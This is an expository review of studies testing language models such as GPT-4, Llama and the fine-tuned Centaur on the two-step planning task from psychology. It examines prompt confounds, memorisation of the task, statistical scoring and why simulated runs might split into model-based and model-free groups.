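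A hundred runs this short can show that a model's average interaction is above zero, but they can't distinguish two groups of runs from one broad spread. GPT-4 could have planned a little in every run or a lot in some of them. Longer runs were difficult at the time because models could only read short texts. A log of 200 days in *CogBench*'s wording would take more than 5,000 tokens, and LLaMA-2 could read about 4,000. Coda-Forno and colleagues shortened two of their other tasks because of this limit. Newer models can read far longer texts, so runs of 200 days are now easy to arrange.

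### Reasoning in text before choosing

Coda-Forno and colleagues also had five models write out their reasoning before choosing: GPT-4, Claude-1, Claude-2, LLaMA-2 and Google's PaLM 2. They used two prompts. With the first, called chain-of-thought, the model was asked to break the problem into steps in at most 100 words. With the second, it was asked to take a step back, name the key concepts and principles in at most 60 words, and then reason with them in another 60. Model-basedness rose by 65% with the first prompt and 119% with the second, averaged over the five models with more weight on the more precise estimates.

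Writing may help because a model can write down an intermediate result, such as which ship usually reaches Blue, and use it in the next step. But a request for key principles may also work as a hint that the game has a structure worth using, like the improved instructions in the human experiments. A useful control would ask for the same amount of writing without mentioning steps or principles. The content of the writing isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because a model can write out a plan and choose for other reasons. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) cites several studies in which a model's written reasoning didn't match the process that produced its answer.

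All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a two-step test of the current leading models, with or without written reasoning. The scores of GPT-4 and Claude-2 do not indicate how their successors would play.

The closest recent evidence comes from simpler games. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini-3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on a choice between two options whose chances of reward changed from time to time. The models almost always repeated an option after a reward, but were much less likely to switch after a failure. The game has no second stage, so it can't separate planning from habit, but the result suggests a problem for the two-step task. Half of the interaction score there comes from trials that end in junk, so a planner that learned from treasure and ignored junk would get only about half the score of one that learned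 from both. Weaker learning from failure, rather than repetition, could also explain GPT-3's weaker effect after junk. Reporting the four stay probabilities separately would show this pattern, which can't be seen in a single interaction score.

### Changing the rewards or the routes

Other tasks can separate planning from stored values without rare trips. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes an experiment in which people learned two chains of places, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. The experimenters then swapped the rewards in one version and the routes to them in another. People experienced the change only in the later part of each chain, and then chose between the two starting points. In both versions, the start that used to be worse was now better.

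| Player | Choice after rewards swap | Choice after routes swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stores a value for each start | Old favourite | Old favourite |
| Stores which places usually follow each start | New best | Old favourite |
| Plans with an up-to-date map | New best | New best |

The player in the middle row uses a successor representation. It has learned which places to expect after each start, but as a whole rather than link by link, so it can't revise these expectations when one link changes. Changing a route therefore distinguishes this player from a planner, while devaluing a reward, as in the older lever experiments, does not. To test a language model, a researcher would write the original chains and then the changed links in the prompt, and ask the model to choose a start once. Repeating this with many sets of names would give a clear result without long runs.

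*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 with a design close to this one. In its simplified two-step game, going left always led to an "Apple" state and going right always led to an "Orange" state. A second choice of left or right then brought a fixed reward. The 70-billion-parameter model played 100 runs of 30 rounds at temperature 1, with random choices in the first seven rounds. It often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter model stayed near chance.

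Demircan and colleagues compared three explanations of the larger model's choices by negative log-likelihood, summed over choices, where lower values mean a better fit. Q-learning, a model-free method that passes value back from later states to earlier ones, scored 2,729. A version that used only immediate rewards scored 2,864, and a rule that repeated frequent actions scored 5,745. The first choice never brought an immediate reward, so the better fit of Q-learning is evidence that Llama took later rewards into account. The comparison didn't include a planner, which would also take later rewards into account. Without rare trips, a planner would also have been hard to distinguish from Q-learning.

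The study included versions in which the rewards or the routes changed halfway through. Demircan and colleagues used them to record the model's internal activity, but did not report whether Llama's first choices after a change matched those of a planner or a model-free learner. Scoring those choices would be a direct test, provided the scoring begins before Llama has had a chance to try the changed route from its starting point.

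Models that reason in text have had some trouble with changed environments. According to the technology news site The Stack, a benchmark called AutumnBench tested the 2025 models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on learning how an unfamiliar environment works and then using that knowledge in new tasks. Its developers concluded that such models couldn't tell when or how to revise what they had learned, and that more computation helped only in some cases. But AutumnBench requires much more than the two-step task does, including deciding which experiments to run, so a model could fail because it explores poorly, even if it plans well in an environment it already understands.

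### Ship names that give away the route

In *CogBench*'s prompt, a typical line of the travel log reads "you boarded the spaceship to planet Y, arrived at planet X". The prompt never gives the 70% and 30% odds, but a model hardly needs them, because each ship is named after the planet it usually reaches. A model could follow a simple rule of naming the planet where the last trip ended if it found treasure there, and the other planet if it found junk. After a rare trip to X that ended in treasure, a model following this rule would choose the ship to X, as a planner would. Its choices would also match the planner's in the other three combinations of reward and transition type, producing the largest possible interaction between the two and no main effect of reward.

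This resembles the reward-as-cue agent, but that agent had to learn its responses over many trials, whereas here the names give the answer from the second trial on. Following the rule may be reasonable, since someone who wants to go to X would take the ship to X. But a high score is then only weak evidence that the model learned the routes from the log or worked out the value of each ship.

Swapping the ships' names would show whether a model follows the names or has learned the routes. Suppose the ship called "to planet X" reaches Y 70% of the time. After finding treasure on Y, a model that has learned the routes would choose that ship, while one that follows names would choose the ship called "to planet Y" and its interaction would turn negative. No published two-step study of prompted models appears to use this control. A milder version gives the ships meaningless names. The prompt in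 *Centaur* (2024), the preprint about the model trained on human choices, calls them S and C, so the player has to learn the routes from experience or instructions.

Other wording matters as well. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) ran 1,200 simulations of slot-machine games with four models. They assigned letters to the machines at random in each run and changed the order of the options from trial to trial, so a preference for one letter or position could not systematically favour the better machine. One version of the prompt listed the outcomes of each round, and the other added a sentence comparing them, which the model could have worked out from the list.

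The added comparisons raised the share of correct choices from 74.6% to 81.5% during training, but lowered it from 77.1% to 73.4% when the machines later appeared in new pairs. The models evidently learned more about which machine won within a pair and less about what each machine was worth. Since a redundant sentence can change what a model learns from the same outcomes, a two-step result from one prompt may not hold for a differently worded one.

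The right control is to test the model on several wordings of one game, keeping the rewards and transitions the same. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) uses four such prompts for Kool and colleagues' redesigned game: the original, one without the instructions, one with the content masked and one with only the history of play. It uses them to test models trained on human choices, but they would suit a general-purpose model equally well. If the model's interaction vanished when the instructions were removed, it would have taken the strategy from the instructions rather than the outcomes. That would still be planning of a sort, as it is in people who plan only after the game is explained to them.

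### A task the model may have read about

Psychologists have written about the two-step task since 2011, and many of their papers describe what a planner does after a rare transition. A model trained on this literature could recognise the task and produce the pattern expected of a planner. The training data of newer models may also include the GPT-3 studies and *CogBench*, along with their prompts.

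Binz and Schulz saw signs of something like this in GPT-3's answers to famous puzzles. In one, the visible sides of four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to say which cards to turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, but it chose A and K when Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K. They considered tasks generated trial by trial a better test, because the exact sequence of outcomes in a run is not in the training text. A model therefore can't recite a whole run, but it can still apply a strategy described in its training text, which takes only one sentence to state.

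In *Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to keep models from recognising the Iowa Gambling Task, where players learn which of four card decks pay off in the long run. They replaced the usual deck names, A to D, with random three-letter strings and varied which string went with which deck. Four decks with large wins and occasional losses are still easy to recognise, and they don't report a comparison with the original names, so the size of any recognition effect is unknown.

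Researchers can start by giving the two-step task new names and a new story, but a more decisive control is a game in which the textbook answer is wrong. For example, the two ships could swap routes halfway through a run without an announcement. A player that keeps applying the old routes will then choose the wrong ship after most treasures, whereas a planner that tracks the routes will recover after a few trips. The researcher should also include a version with a new story and no swap, to check that the model can play the unfamiliar game at all. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a related control for agents that move around a grid. It changes the layout without changing the difficulty and checks whether the agent's behaviour stays the same. There seems to be no published two-step test of a general-purpose model with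 either control.

### Differences that an average conceals

None of these studies reports how two-step scores vary across runs of the same model. Demircan and colleagues' finding that Llama "often" learned the best route implies that in some runs it did not, but the average reward can't show whether those runs form a separate group. GPT-3's pooled averages are also compatible with two groups of runs.

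The control is to score long runs individually and compare them with simulations, as described earlier. Sampling methods should also be compared separately. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) uses a workable design for this on a different task. It reports 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B at temperature 1, further results at temperature zero for the models that allow it, and a version with step-by-step reasoning for three of the four. A two-step study could use the same design, but would need more runs to detect a small second group.

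Randomizing the ship names stops a preference for one letter from biasing the average, but it can also make runs differ from each other. If a model planned well with ships called S and C and badly with ships called X and Y, its scores could have two peaks that only reflect the two sets of names. Researchers should therefore record the wording of every run and check for two groups among runs that share the same prompt.

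## Centaur, a model trained on human choices whose runs form two groups

The claim that a language model's runs of the two-step task form two groups is based on a single plot of Centaur's play in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Centaur had already been trained on the choices of hundreds of people who had played some version of the task, whereas GPT-3 and the models in *CogBench* were given it only in a prompt.

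### How Centaur was made

Binz and colleagues made Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they transcribed into text by hand. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, in tasks that include slot-machine games, gambles, memory tests and grammar questions. Each text records one person's complete session, with the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. The team kept each text to roughly 32,768 tokens.

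Language models usually learn by predicting every token of a text, but Centaur was trained only on its predictions of the human responses. Where the text recorded that a person boarded ship S, training adjusted the model to give S a higher probability. Its predictions of the instructions, the planets and the treasure were ignored. Centaur was therefore trained to choose what people chose, whether or not that earned them anything.

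Fine-tuning left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added small matrices beside them. If a layer multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix $W$, the fine-tuned layer computes

$$Y = XW + \alpha\,X L_1 L_2 ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor and training changes only $L_1$ and $L_2$. These matrices are long and thin. If $W$ has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers, while an $L_1$ with 8 columns and an $L_2$ with 8 rows hold 128,000 between them. Over the whole model, the additions came to 0.15% of Llama's parameters. Training went through the data once and took about five days on one graphics processor. Longer training led to overfitting, where a model learns details of its training data that don't carry over to new data.

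Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the people in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Averaged over all experiments, the negative log-likelihood on the held-out people was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for the models psychologists had designed for each task. Three other versions of Llama, fine-tuned for purposes such as following instructions and reasoning, predicted people's choices no better than the original, so Centaur's improvement must come from the human data.

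The team also found no evidence that Llama had memorised any of the experiments during its original training. They looked for texts that become suspiciously easy to predict after the first few words. This method would not detect a model that had only read about the two-step task.

### The two-step games in the training data

Psych-101 contains three two-step datasets, which together make up about 1.6% of its choices. The supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* includes one example transcript from each.

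| Game in the example transcript | People in the set | Choices in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of ships, 200 days, fivefold treasure on some days | 181 | 52,861 |
| Two pairs of ships, 125 days, treasure or harmful "antimatter" | 367 | 67,041 |
| One pair of ships with common and rare trips, two aliens per planet | 139 | 55,878 |

The first two transcripts come from versions of Kool and colleagues' redesigned game, in which each ship always flies to the same planet. Only the third shows rare trips. But the first two sets cover two experiments each, and they average 292 and 183 choices per person, too many for games with one choice a day over 200 or 125 days. Some people must have made more choices than the examples show, perhaps because they played the original game and also chose between aliens.

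Centaur therefore learned from several games, and the patterns of choices that model-based and model-free strategies produce differ from game to game. Classifying a simulated run as model-based requires knowing which game Centaur was playing.

### Predicting people in an unfamiliar story

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the magic-carpet version of the task, which is not in Psych-101, using the choices of the 24 people in Feher da Silva and Hare's experiment. The table gives the prediction errors on this test and those for held-out players of the spaceship games, which come from the preprint, *Centaur*.

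| People predicted | Centaur | Llama | Blended learning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out players of the spaceship games | 0.500 | 0.608 | 0.604 |
| Players of the magic-carpet game | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

An error of 0.51 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of 60% to the choice the person made. Llama gave 53% and the blended model 54%, while guessing would give 50%. Centaur's lead was about as large with carpets as with spaceships, so what it learned in fine-tuning doesn't depend on the words "spaceship" and "alien".

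The carpet text names the mountain that each carpet usually flies to and attributes the exceptions to a strong wind, whereas the spaceship transcript with rare trips mentions only that each ship has a usual planet. This extra help can't account for Centaur's lead over Llama, because both models received the same text.

The significance tests in the paper treat all 9,702 choices as independent, although they come from 24 people, so the p-values are too small. The difference is probably still real, because the comparison with the blended model has a t-value of −20.7, whose magnitude would exceed 4 even if the true standard error were five times as large.

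A low error on these people is weak evidence that Centaur can predict both kinds of player. Feher da Silva and Hare wrote that the story instructions "eliminated all evidence of model-free learning", and the median fitted weight in this group was 0.76. The score also averages over both choices in each trial. One of these is between two lamps on the same mountain, and planners and model-free learners make that choice in the same way.

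### Where the lead over the blended model comes from

The blended model was at a disadvantage compared with Centaur. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters for everyone to data from a spaceship experiment, then used those parameters unchanged for the carpet players. Centaur's parameters were also fixed, but its input includes each person's earlier choices, so it can adjust its predictions to that person during the session.

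A rough calculation suggests that Centaur would gain little from recognising which players are planners, so this probably doesn't explain its lead. Suppose half the players are model-free and stay 80% of the time after a rare trip that ends in treasure, and half are planners who stay 40% of the time. The best single prediction for all players is 60%, which gives an average error of 0.673 on these choices. Predicting 80% for the model-free players and 40% for the planners would lower the error to 0.587. After rare trips that end in junk, the probabilities are the other way round and the gain is the same.

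After common trips, though, the two kinds of player behave alike, so there is no gain. Averaged over all choices of ship, the gain falls from 0.086 to 0.026, and including the lamp choices would halve that. Centaur's lead was 0.10, so most of it must come from something else, such as how often a particular person repeats a choice regardless of the outcome, or how random that person's choices are.

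*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reaches a similar conclusion about Centaur in general. This reanalysis separated task information from the record of earlier choices and found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from sequential dependencies, which are patterns in how a person's choices follow one another. For example, someone who has pressed the left key four times in a row may well press it again, whatever the task.

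Binz and colleagues' own results also show that, in two experiments, Centaur's lead over the psychologists' models depended on seeing a person's earlier answers. Both experiments were made up of separate questions, one about gambles and the other about smaller rewards now or larger ones later. For each, the team estimated a noise ceiling, the best score a model could reach given how inconsistently people answer. Centaur scored well above it, which is possible because the estimate ignores a person's earlier answers and Centaur could read them. When Centaur had to predict each answer without the others, it only matched the psychologists' models, at about half the ceiling.

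The two-step task is a harder case because playing it well requires using the history, and even a planner needs to remember which alien gave treasure. To test whether Centaur's predictions depend on the outcomes or only on the choices, researchers could delete the outcomes from the transcripts and measure how much the error rises. To test whether it uses the instructions, they could replace them with an order to press one key every time. If Centaur relied on the instructions, it would start to predict that key, whereas if it relied on the record of choices, its predictions would change little.

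Comparisons with other language models need some care as well. Researchers can read Centaur's probabilities directly, but some commercial models return only a choice, and the probability then has to be estimated by asking many times. With $n$ samples per choice, the noise in these estimates raises the average error by about

$$\frac{1}{2n}.$$

For ten samples this is 0.05, half of Centaur's lead over the blended model. The formula also leaves out cases where the person's choice never appears in the samples. The estimated probability of that choice is then zero and the error is infinite, so the researcher has to pick a minimum probability, which affects the result. Ranking an error estimated from samples against one calculated from exact probabilities requires a correction.

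### The claim about two groups

All these results concern one-step-ahead prediction, but the two groups appeared in open-loop simulation, where Centaur played whole runs with its own earlier choices as input. Binz and colleagues write that Centaur, like people, produced runs in which learning was "purely model-free, purely model-based and mixtures thereof", and cite as evidence "the bimodal distribution" in a plot of the runs. They take this to mean that Centaur reproduces both the behaviour of an average person and the spread of behaviour across a population. The preprint has nearly the same sentence but does not call the distribution bimodal.

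The plot shows the density of runs by the reward earned and "a parameter indicating how model-based learning was". Neither the paper nor its supplement gives a formula for that parameter or reports a test for two peaks. They also don't report how many runs Centaur played, which version of the game it played, or which people it was compared with. The team's published code may answer some of these questions.

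The paper's text gives numbers for its other two simulations but not for the two-step one. In the horizon task, a game with two slot machines, Centaur averaged 54.12 points and people averaged 52.78, and an equivalence test supported the conclusion that these averages differ by less than three points. In a game about predicting other players, Centaur was right about human players 64% of the time and about artificial ones 35% of the time, and the paper reports a statistical test for this result too.

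Centaur probably played a version of the game with rare trips, because the reward scale is marked from 0.2 to 0.8. That range would suit a game of treasure or junk, where the average reward is the share of trials that brought treasure. In games that give several pieces at a time, averages would usually fall outside that range.

The peaks are harder to interpret because the plot combines reward and model-basedness. Suppose two equally large groups of runs differ by 1.5 standard deviations in each. Their centres are then about 2.1 standard deviations apart on the plot, just enough for two peaks, although a plot of model-basedness alone would have only one. In the original game, planners earn no more than model-free learners, so a difference in reward between the groups would suggest that they differ in something besides planning. Plotting model-basedness by itself would show whether it has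 two peaks of its own.

Two peaks would also not show that any run was purely model-based or purely model-free. That depends on where the peaks are and what a score there means. The published weights of human players do not establish that people form two groups either.

The same paper separately reports model-basedness in *CogBench*'s 20-day game. Centaur scored closer to the human average than Llama did (z = 9.6), by far the clearest change among the benchmark's ten behavioural measures. It also found more treasure, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.072). This is good evidence that fine-tuning changed Centaur's average behaviour in a two-step game.

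### A scale from −0.5 to 1.5

The model-basedness axis runs from −0.5 to 1.5, but the mixing weight of the blended model in the supplement can only lie between 0 and 1. The paper doesn't explain the difference. At least four kinds of score could fit on such an axis.

| Possible score | Purely model-free run | Purely model-based run | Why the plot could pass 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight limited to 0–1 | 0 | 1 | Smoothing |
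| Mixing weight without limits | About 0 | About 1 | Estimation error, smoothing |
| Reward-by-transition interaction | About 0 | Depends on learning rate and slope | The score has no such limits |
| *CogBench*'s rescaled interaction | About 0 | Depends also on the average person | The score has no such limits |

The meaning of a peak at 1 depends on the measure. On either mixing weight, it would indicate runs of nearly pure planning, whereas on *CogBench*'s score it would indicate runs as model-based as the average person, who usually combines model-based and model-free choice.

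Smoothing is a simple explanation and may be the right one. If the bell curves in the density plot had a standard deviation of about 0.17, the curves for runs at exactly 0 and 1 would reach about −0.5 and 1.5, three standard deviations out.

If the score was the supplement's mixing weight, there is another complication. The fitting program doesn't estimate $w$ directly. It estimates a number $\tau$, which can take any value, and converts it with

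$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau}} .$$

This conversion can create two peaks in the distribution of $w$ even when the distribution of $\tau$ has only one. Raising $\tau$ by 0.1 raises $w$ by about 0.025 near $\tau = 0$, but by less than 0.002 near $\tau = 4$. Runs with $\tau$ far from 0 therefore all have $w$ close to 0 or 1, even if their values of $\tau$ differ widely. If $\tau$ is normally distributed around 0, the distribution of $w$ has two peaks whenever the standard deviation of $\tau$ is greater than $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. With a standard deviation of 2, the peaks are at about 0.02 and 0.98.

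If Centaur's runs were about 200 trials long and the two peaks are pronounced, measurement error around a single true weight of 0.5 is unlikely to explain them. Shahar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.61 between true and recovered weights in 200-trial runs. If the true weights are spread evenly and the errors simply add to them, this implies a standard error of about 0.375 for one run's $w$. Near the middle of the scale, that is equivalent to a standard deviation of 1.5 in $\tau$. This is barely past the threshold for two peaks, and the smoothing just described would remove such faint peaks. Measurement error would be a more plausible explanation if the runs were much shorter or the choices very random.

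A broad spread in $\tau$ is harder to rule out. If $\tau$ varied smoothly between runs with a standard deviation of 4, a plot of $w$ would have two clear peaks even after smoothing, while a plot of $\tau$ would have one. Many runs would be close to pure planning or pure model-free learning, but they would lie on a continuous range with no gap between the two kinds. Plotting the model-based and model-free weights separately for each run would help to distinguish this case from two clusters.

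### Good predictions and stuck simulations

A model can predict people's choices well without playing as they do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Musslick, 2025) gives the example of reversal learning, a task in which the better option changes partway through and players have to notice. A model built only to predict people's choices may, when it plays by itself, repeat the same choice indefinitely, even after the reversal, when people would adapt. Musslick therefore tested small and large versions of Centaur, the matching Llama models, and models designed for each task on both predicting and generating choices. Reversal learning was one of the three tasks, and it belongs to a family of slot-machine games that Centaur was trained on.

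A model can predict people's choices well and still play very differently from them. Suppose a person chooses machine A for 50 trials, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses machine B for the next 50. A model that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice will be wrong only once after the first trial, when the person switches. The person's choice of B then appears in the text, so the model predicts the remaining trials correctly. If the same model plays alone and starts with A, it chooses A for all 100 trials, because no switch to B ever appears in the text.

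The strength of this effect depends on how the researcher selects the model's choices. If the model gives its last choice a probability of 0.8, random draws will make it switch on one trial in five, though not at the moments when a person would. If the researcher always takes the most probable option, the model never switches. The model would predict people's choices well either way. For people who repeat 80% of their choices, always predicting a repeat with probability 0.8 gives an error of 0.50, about the same as Centaur's error in the two-step task.

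Musslick describes Centaur's ability to generate behaviour as "largely untested" in the original study, whereas Binz and colleagues think their three simulations confirm it. Centaur's success in the horizon task is weak evidence about two-step runs. The horizon task consists of many short games, in which players follow instructed choices and then make one or six of their own, so a tendency to repeat a choice has little time to build up before the next game starts. In reversal learning, the tendency can last to the end of the run. The same can happen in a two-step run of 200 trials, which uses the same two ships throughout.

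Reversal learning doesn't test planning, since the task has no map to plan with, but the example suggests checking whether any of Centaur's two-step runs got stuck on one ship. In such a run, all four stay probabilities would be close to 1, so the reward effect and the interaction would both be close to 0. A score based on the interaction alone would put the run among the purely model-free ones, even though reward had no influence on its choices. A fitted $w$ would mean little, because a stickiness term could explain nearly every choice. Reporting each run's overall stay rate next to its model-basedness would show whether the model-free group contains such runs.

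### Repeating the simulation

Centaur and the training part of Psych-101 are public, so other researchers can repeat the two-step simulation without training a model. According to the supplement, Centaur takes around 30 minutes to play a typical two-step experiment, while a person takes 20. Two hundred runs would take about 100 hours on one machine, or less if split across several. A repeat could use the game with rare trips, keep the wording identical in every run, and publish the model-based weight, model-free weight and stay rate for each run.

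Comparing Centaur's runs with people requires a separate test, because two distributions can both have two peaks but differ in where the peaks are or in the share of scores around each. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of people and the share of runs below each score, and uses the largest difference. With 100 people and 100 runs, that difference must reach about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level. If 15% of people were planners and Centaur produced none, the true difference would be about 0.15, and the test would often fail to detect it. With 500 of each, a difference of 0.09 would be enough.

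## Why runs of the same model may divide into two groups

All of Centaur's runs use the same weights, so two runs can differ only in the wording of the prompt, the random sampling of the model's choices, and chance events in the game (where the ships land and which aliens give treasure). The wording can vary even within one experiment. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), Centaur simulated 25 participants per experiment at temperature 1, and each participant had its own random labels for the options.

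These differences make runs diverge, but they don't by themselves produce two groups. If the model blended model-based and model-free values by the same weight in every run, luck would change which ship had the higher value but not the weight, so the fitted weights of long runs would form one peak. If two groups remain after a researcher rules out false peaks from fitting, something must make the model's way of choosing differ between runs. The model might imitate different kinds of people, amplify its own early choices, turn slight leanings into near-certain choices, or interpret the task in different ways. More than one of these could contribute.

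### Imitating a mixed population

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model can infer from a text what kind of agent probably produced it, and that this inference can shape how the model continues the text. The supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* similarly argues that, to predict a person's choices well, Centaur "requires a representation of that person". When Centaur plays alone, its own choices take the place of the person's, so it may infer a kind of player from them and continue as that kind of player would.

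Without such an inference, training on a mixed population should lead to graded runs. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025), a paper on programs that learn from demonstrations, points out that learning a single policy averages the demonstrators' different ways of behaving. In the earlier example, half the population are model-free players, who stay 80% of the time after a rare trip that ends in treasure, and half are planners, who stay 40% of the time. A model that learned from these people but based each choice only on the last trial would stay 60% of the time after such a trip in every run when playing alone.

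A model that also uses earlier choices would start with a 60% probability of staying, but this would change with its choices. If it happens to switch on the first such trial, the probability that the player is a planner rises from 50% to 75%, and the probability of staying next time falls to 50%. After a second switch, the two probabilities are 90% and 44%. If it stays the first time instead, the probability that the player is a planner falls to 33%, and the probability of staying next time rises to 67%.

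For a model that predicts this population perfectly, the probability of a whole run's choices is

$$\prod_t P(c_t \mid h_t) = \pi \prod_t P_{MB}(c_t \mid h_t) + (1-\pi)\prod_t P_{MF}(c_t \mid h_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the choice on trial $t$, $h_t$ is everything before it, and $\pi$ is the share of planners in the training data. The right-hand side also describes picking a planner or a model-free player at random and letting that player finish the run. Drawing one choice at a time from perfect predictions therefore produces the two kinds of run in the same proportions as in the population. With the stay probabilities above and their mirror image after junk, it typically takes about eight rare trips, or 27 trials, before one kind of player reaches a probability of 95%.

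Treating one's own choices as evidence about their cause is usually a mistake. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the model has to choose without this information, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, because every opened box in the records contained one. The model can avoid this error by learning from the outcome of a choice but not from having made it. In the two-step task, the outcomes depend on the ships and aliens, not on the kind of player, so a model that learned only from outcomes would keep the probability of a planner at 50% and produce graded runs. A model that also treated its own choices as evidence about which kind of player it was could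 reproduce a mixed population.

Some evidence suggests that models trained on human choices use information about the individual. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had about 600 people complete several tasks each, then trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their record in another. For choices involving risk or delay, the prediction error was 0.79 with the right person's record, 0.86 with someone else's and 0.89 with none. The differences were smaller in slot-machine games (0.77, 0.80 and 0.81). A similar model trained only on Psych-101 also predicted better with the right person's record. However, the study didn't include the two-step task, and in one slot-machine game the cross-task model predicted a narrower range of performance than people actually showed. A model that imitates people with this accuracy might reproduce a population's average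 better than its extremes.

The imitation account also requires two kinds of human player, which the published human weights don't establish. If people's weights vary smoothly, a perfect imitator's runs should vary smoothly too. The account would be wrong if Centaur's runs still divided into two groups after training on players who all use the same blend of model-based and model-free choice.

### Feedback from the model's own choices

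A model can also amplify its early choices without inferring anything about a person. Language models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text, and when a model plays alone, those patterns come from its own choices.

Suppose two runs start identically. The model boards ship X, makes a rare trip to Blue and finds treasure, and is then equally likely to choose either ship. The random draw picks X again in run A and Y in run B. From then on, the model follows a simple copying rule. Whenever a rare trip ends in treasure, its odds of staying with the same ship are the square of (stays + 1) / (switches + 1), counting its earlier choices after such trips. The table shows what happens if each run keeps drawing its more likely choice.

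| Earlier trips of this kind | Chance of staying in run A | Chance of staying in run B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% |

After these trips, run A looks model-free and run B looks like a planner, although the same rule produced both. With weaker copying, where the odds equalled the ratio itself instead of its square, the long-run rate of staying would be spread evenly from 0 to 100% across runs. Two groups form only if the model picks the majority choice more often than its past share, or starts with so little preference of its own that the first few choices dominate.

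The best evidence of this kind for Centaur comes from the reversal-learning task mentioned earlier, where the better of two slot machines changes after 50 trials. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) ran Centaur at temperature 1 with 32 random seeds and the same starting prompt. In some runs it chose one machine on every trial after the first few, even after the reversal. In others it chose each machine between 40% and 60% of the time, as if at random. Because the weights and starting prompt were the same, the differences between these runs must have come from random draws. But the supplement shows only a selection of individual runs, so it isn't clear how many others fell in between.

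General-purpose models can also get stuck on one option. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which three models chose between two planets that each gave treasure 25% of the time. Each setting had 200 runs of 100 trials. At temperature zero, Gemini-2.5 chose planet X on 61% of trials on average, but in 95% of runs it chose the same planet on at least 80% of trials. The models almost always started with X, so whether early choices gave treasure largely determined which planet a run got stuck on.

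Wang and colleagues attribute the two groups to slow learning and near-deterministic choice. Their fitted slope was close to 5, the highest value they allowed. But if one planet's value is 0.25 and the other's is 0, a slope of 5 gives only a 78% probability of choosing the better planet, whereas DeepSeek at temperature zero repeated its choice after 97% of failures. Their model probably also needs a term for simple repetition, which they suggest testing.

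In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) replaced one token at a time in an answer from GPT-3.5 with a likely alternative, and generated many continuations from each point. Sometimes a single token changed the final answer. Researchers could adapt this method to find where two-step runs diverge. They would replace one early choice of ship, let the model finish the run many times with each choice, and compare how model-based the continuations are. If continuations of the same 50 trials divided into two groups as evenly as unrelated runs do, early choices couldn't be separating the groups.

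Imitation would also pass that test, but the two accounts differ on which habits go together. A planner who switches after a rare trip to treasure also tends to stay after a rare trip to junk. A model that imitates planners should show both tendencies in the same runs, whereas a model that copies its own choices separately for each kind of outcome could easily acquire one tendency without the other.

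### Near-certain choices

Language models often put almost all their probability on one option, even when the instructions ask for a mixture. A model that slightly prefers one option may therefore choose it almost every time.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), a November study of six recent models, is the most thorough test. One part used matching pennies, a two-player game in which one player wins more if their choices match and the other if they differ, so a predictable player can be exploited. In another part, which had no opponent, the models were asked to give one letter with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%, and another letter the rest of the time.

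None of the models reliably produced the stated rates without a tool for drawing random numbers. When the two probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 of its immediate answers. Reasoning before answering made choices more deterministic. Qwen3.8's average error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points, and Nemotron chose the less likely letter in 46 of 3,840 replies, compared with 1,450 without reasoning. With a random-number tool, all six models came close to the stated rates.

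An even average could also come from opposite fixed choices. In the version of matching pennies where both players should choose evenly, Gemma 4 picked the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies when it used reasoning and played the side that wants to match. Foster had listed each option first half the time, so the model chose each one exactly 50% of the time. These were separate one-off decisions, but two-step runs could divide in the same way if the ships' names or order were randomised once per run.

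Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, seems to make models worse at matching a requested distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. They also compared three smaller models before and after instruction tuning, measuring the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. Averaged over five targets, this share rose from 19% to 34% for Llama, from 20% to 45% for Mistral and from 20% to 54% for Qwen. On the 70/30 target, however, the tuned Llama was closer than the original.

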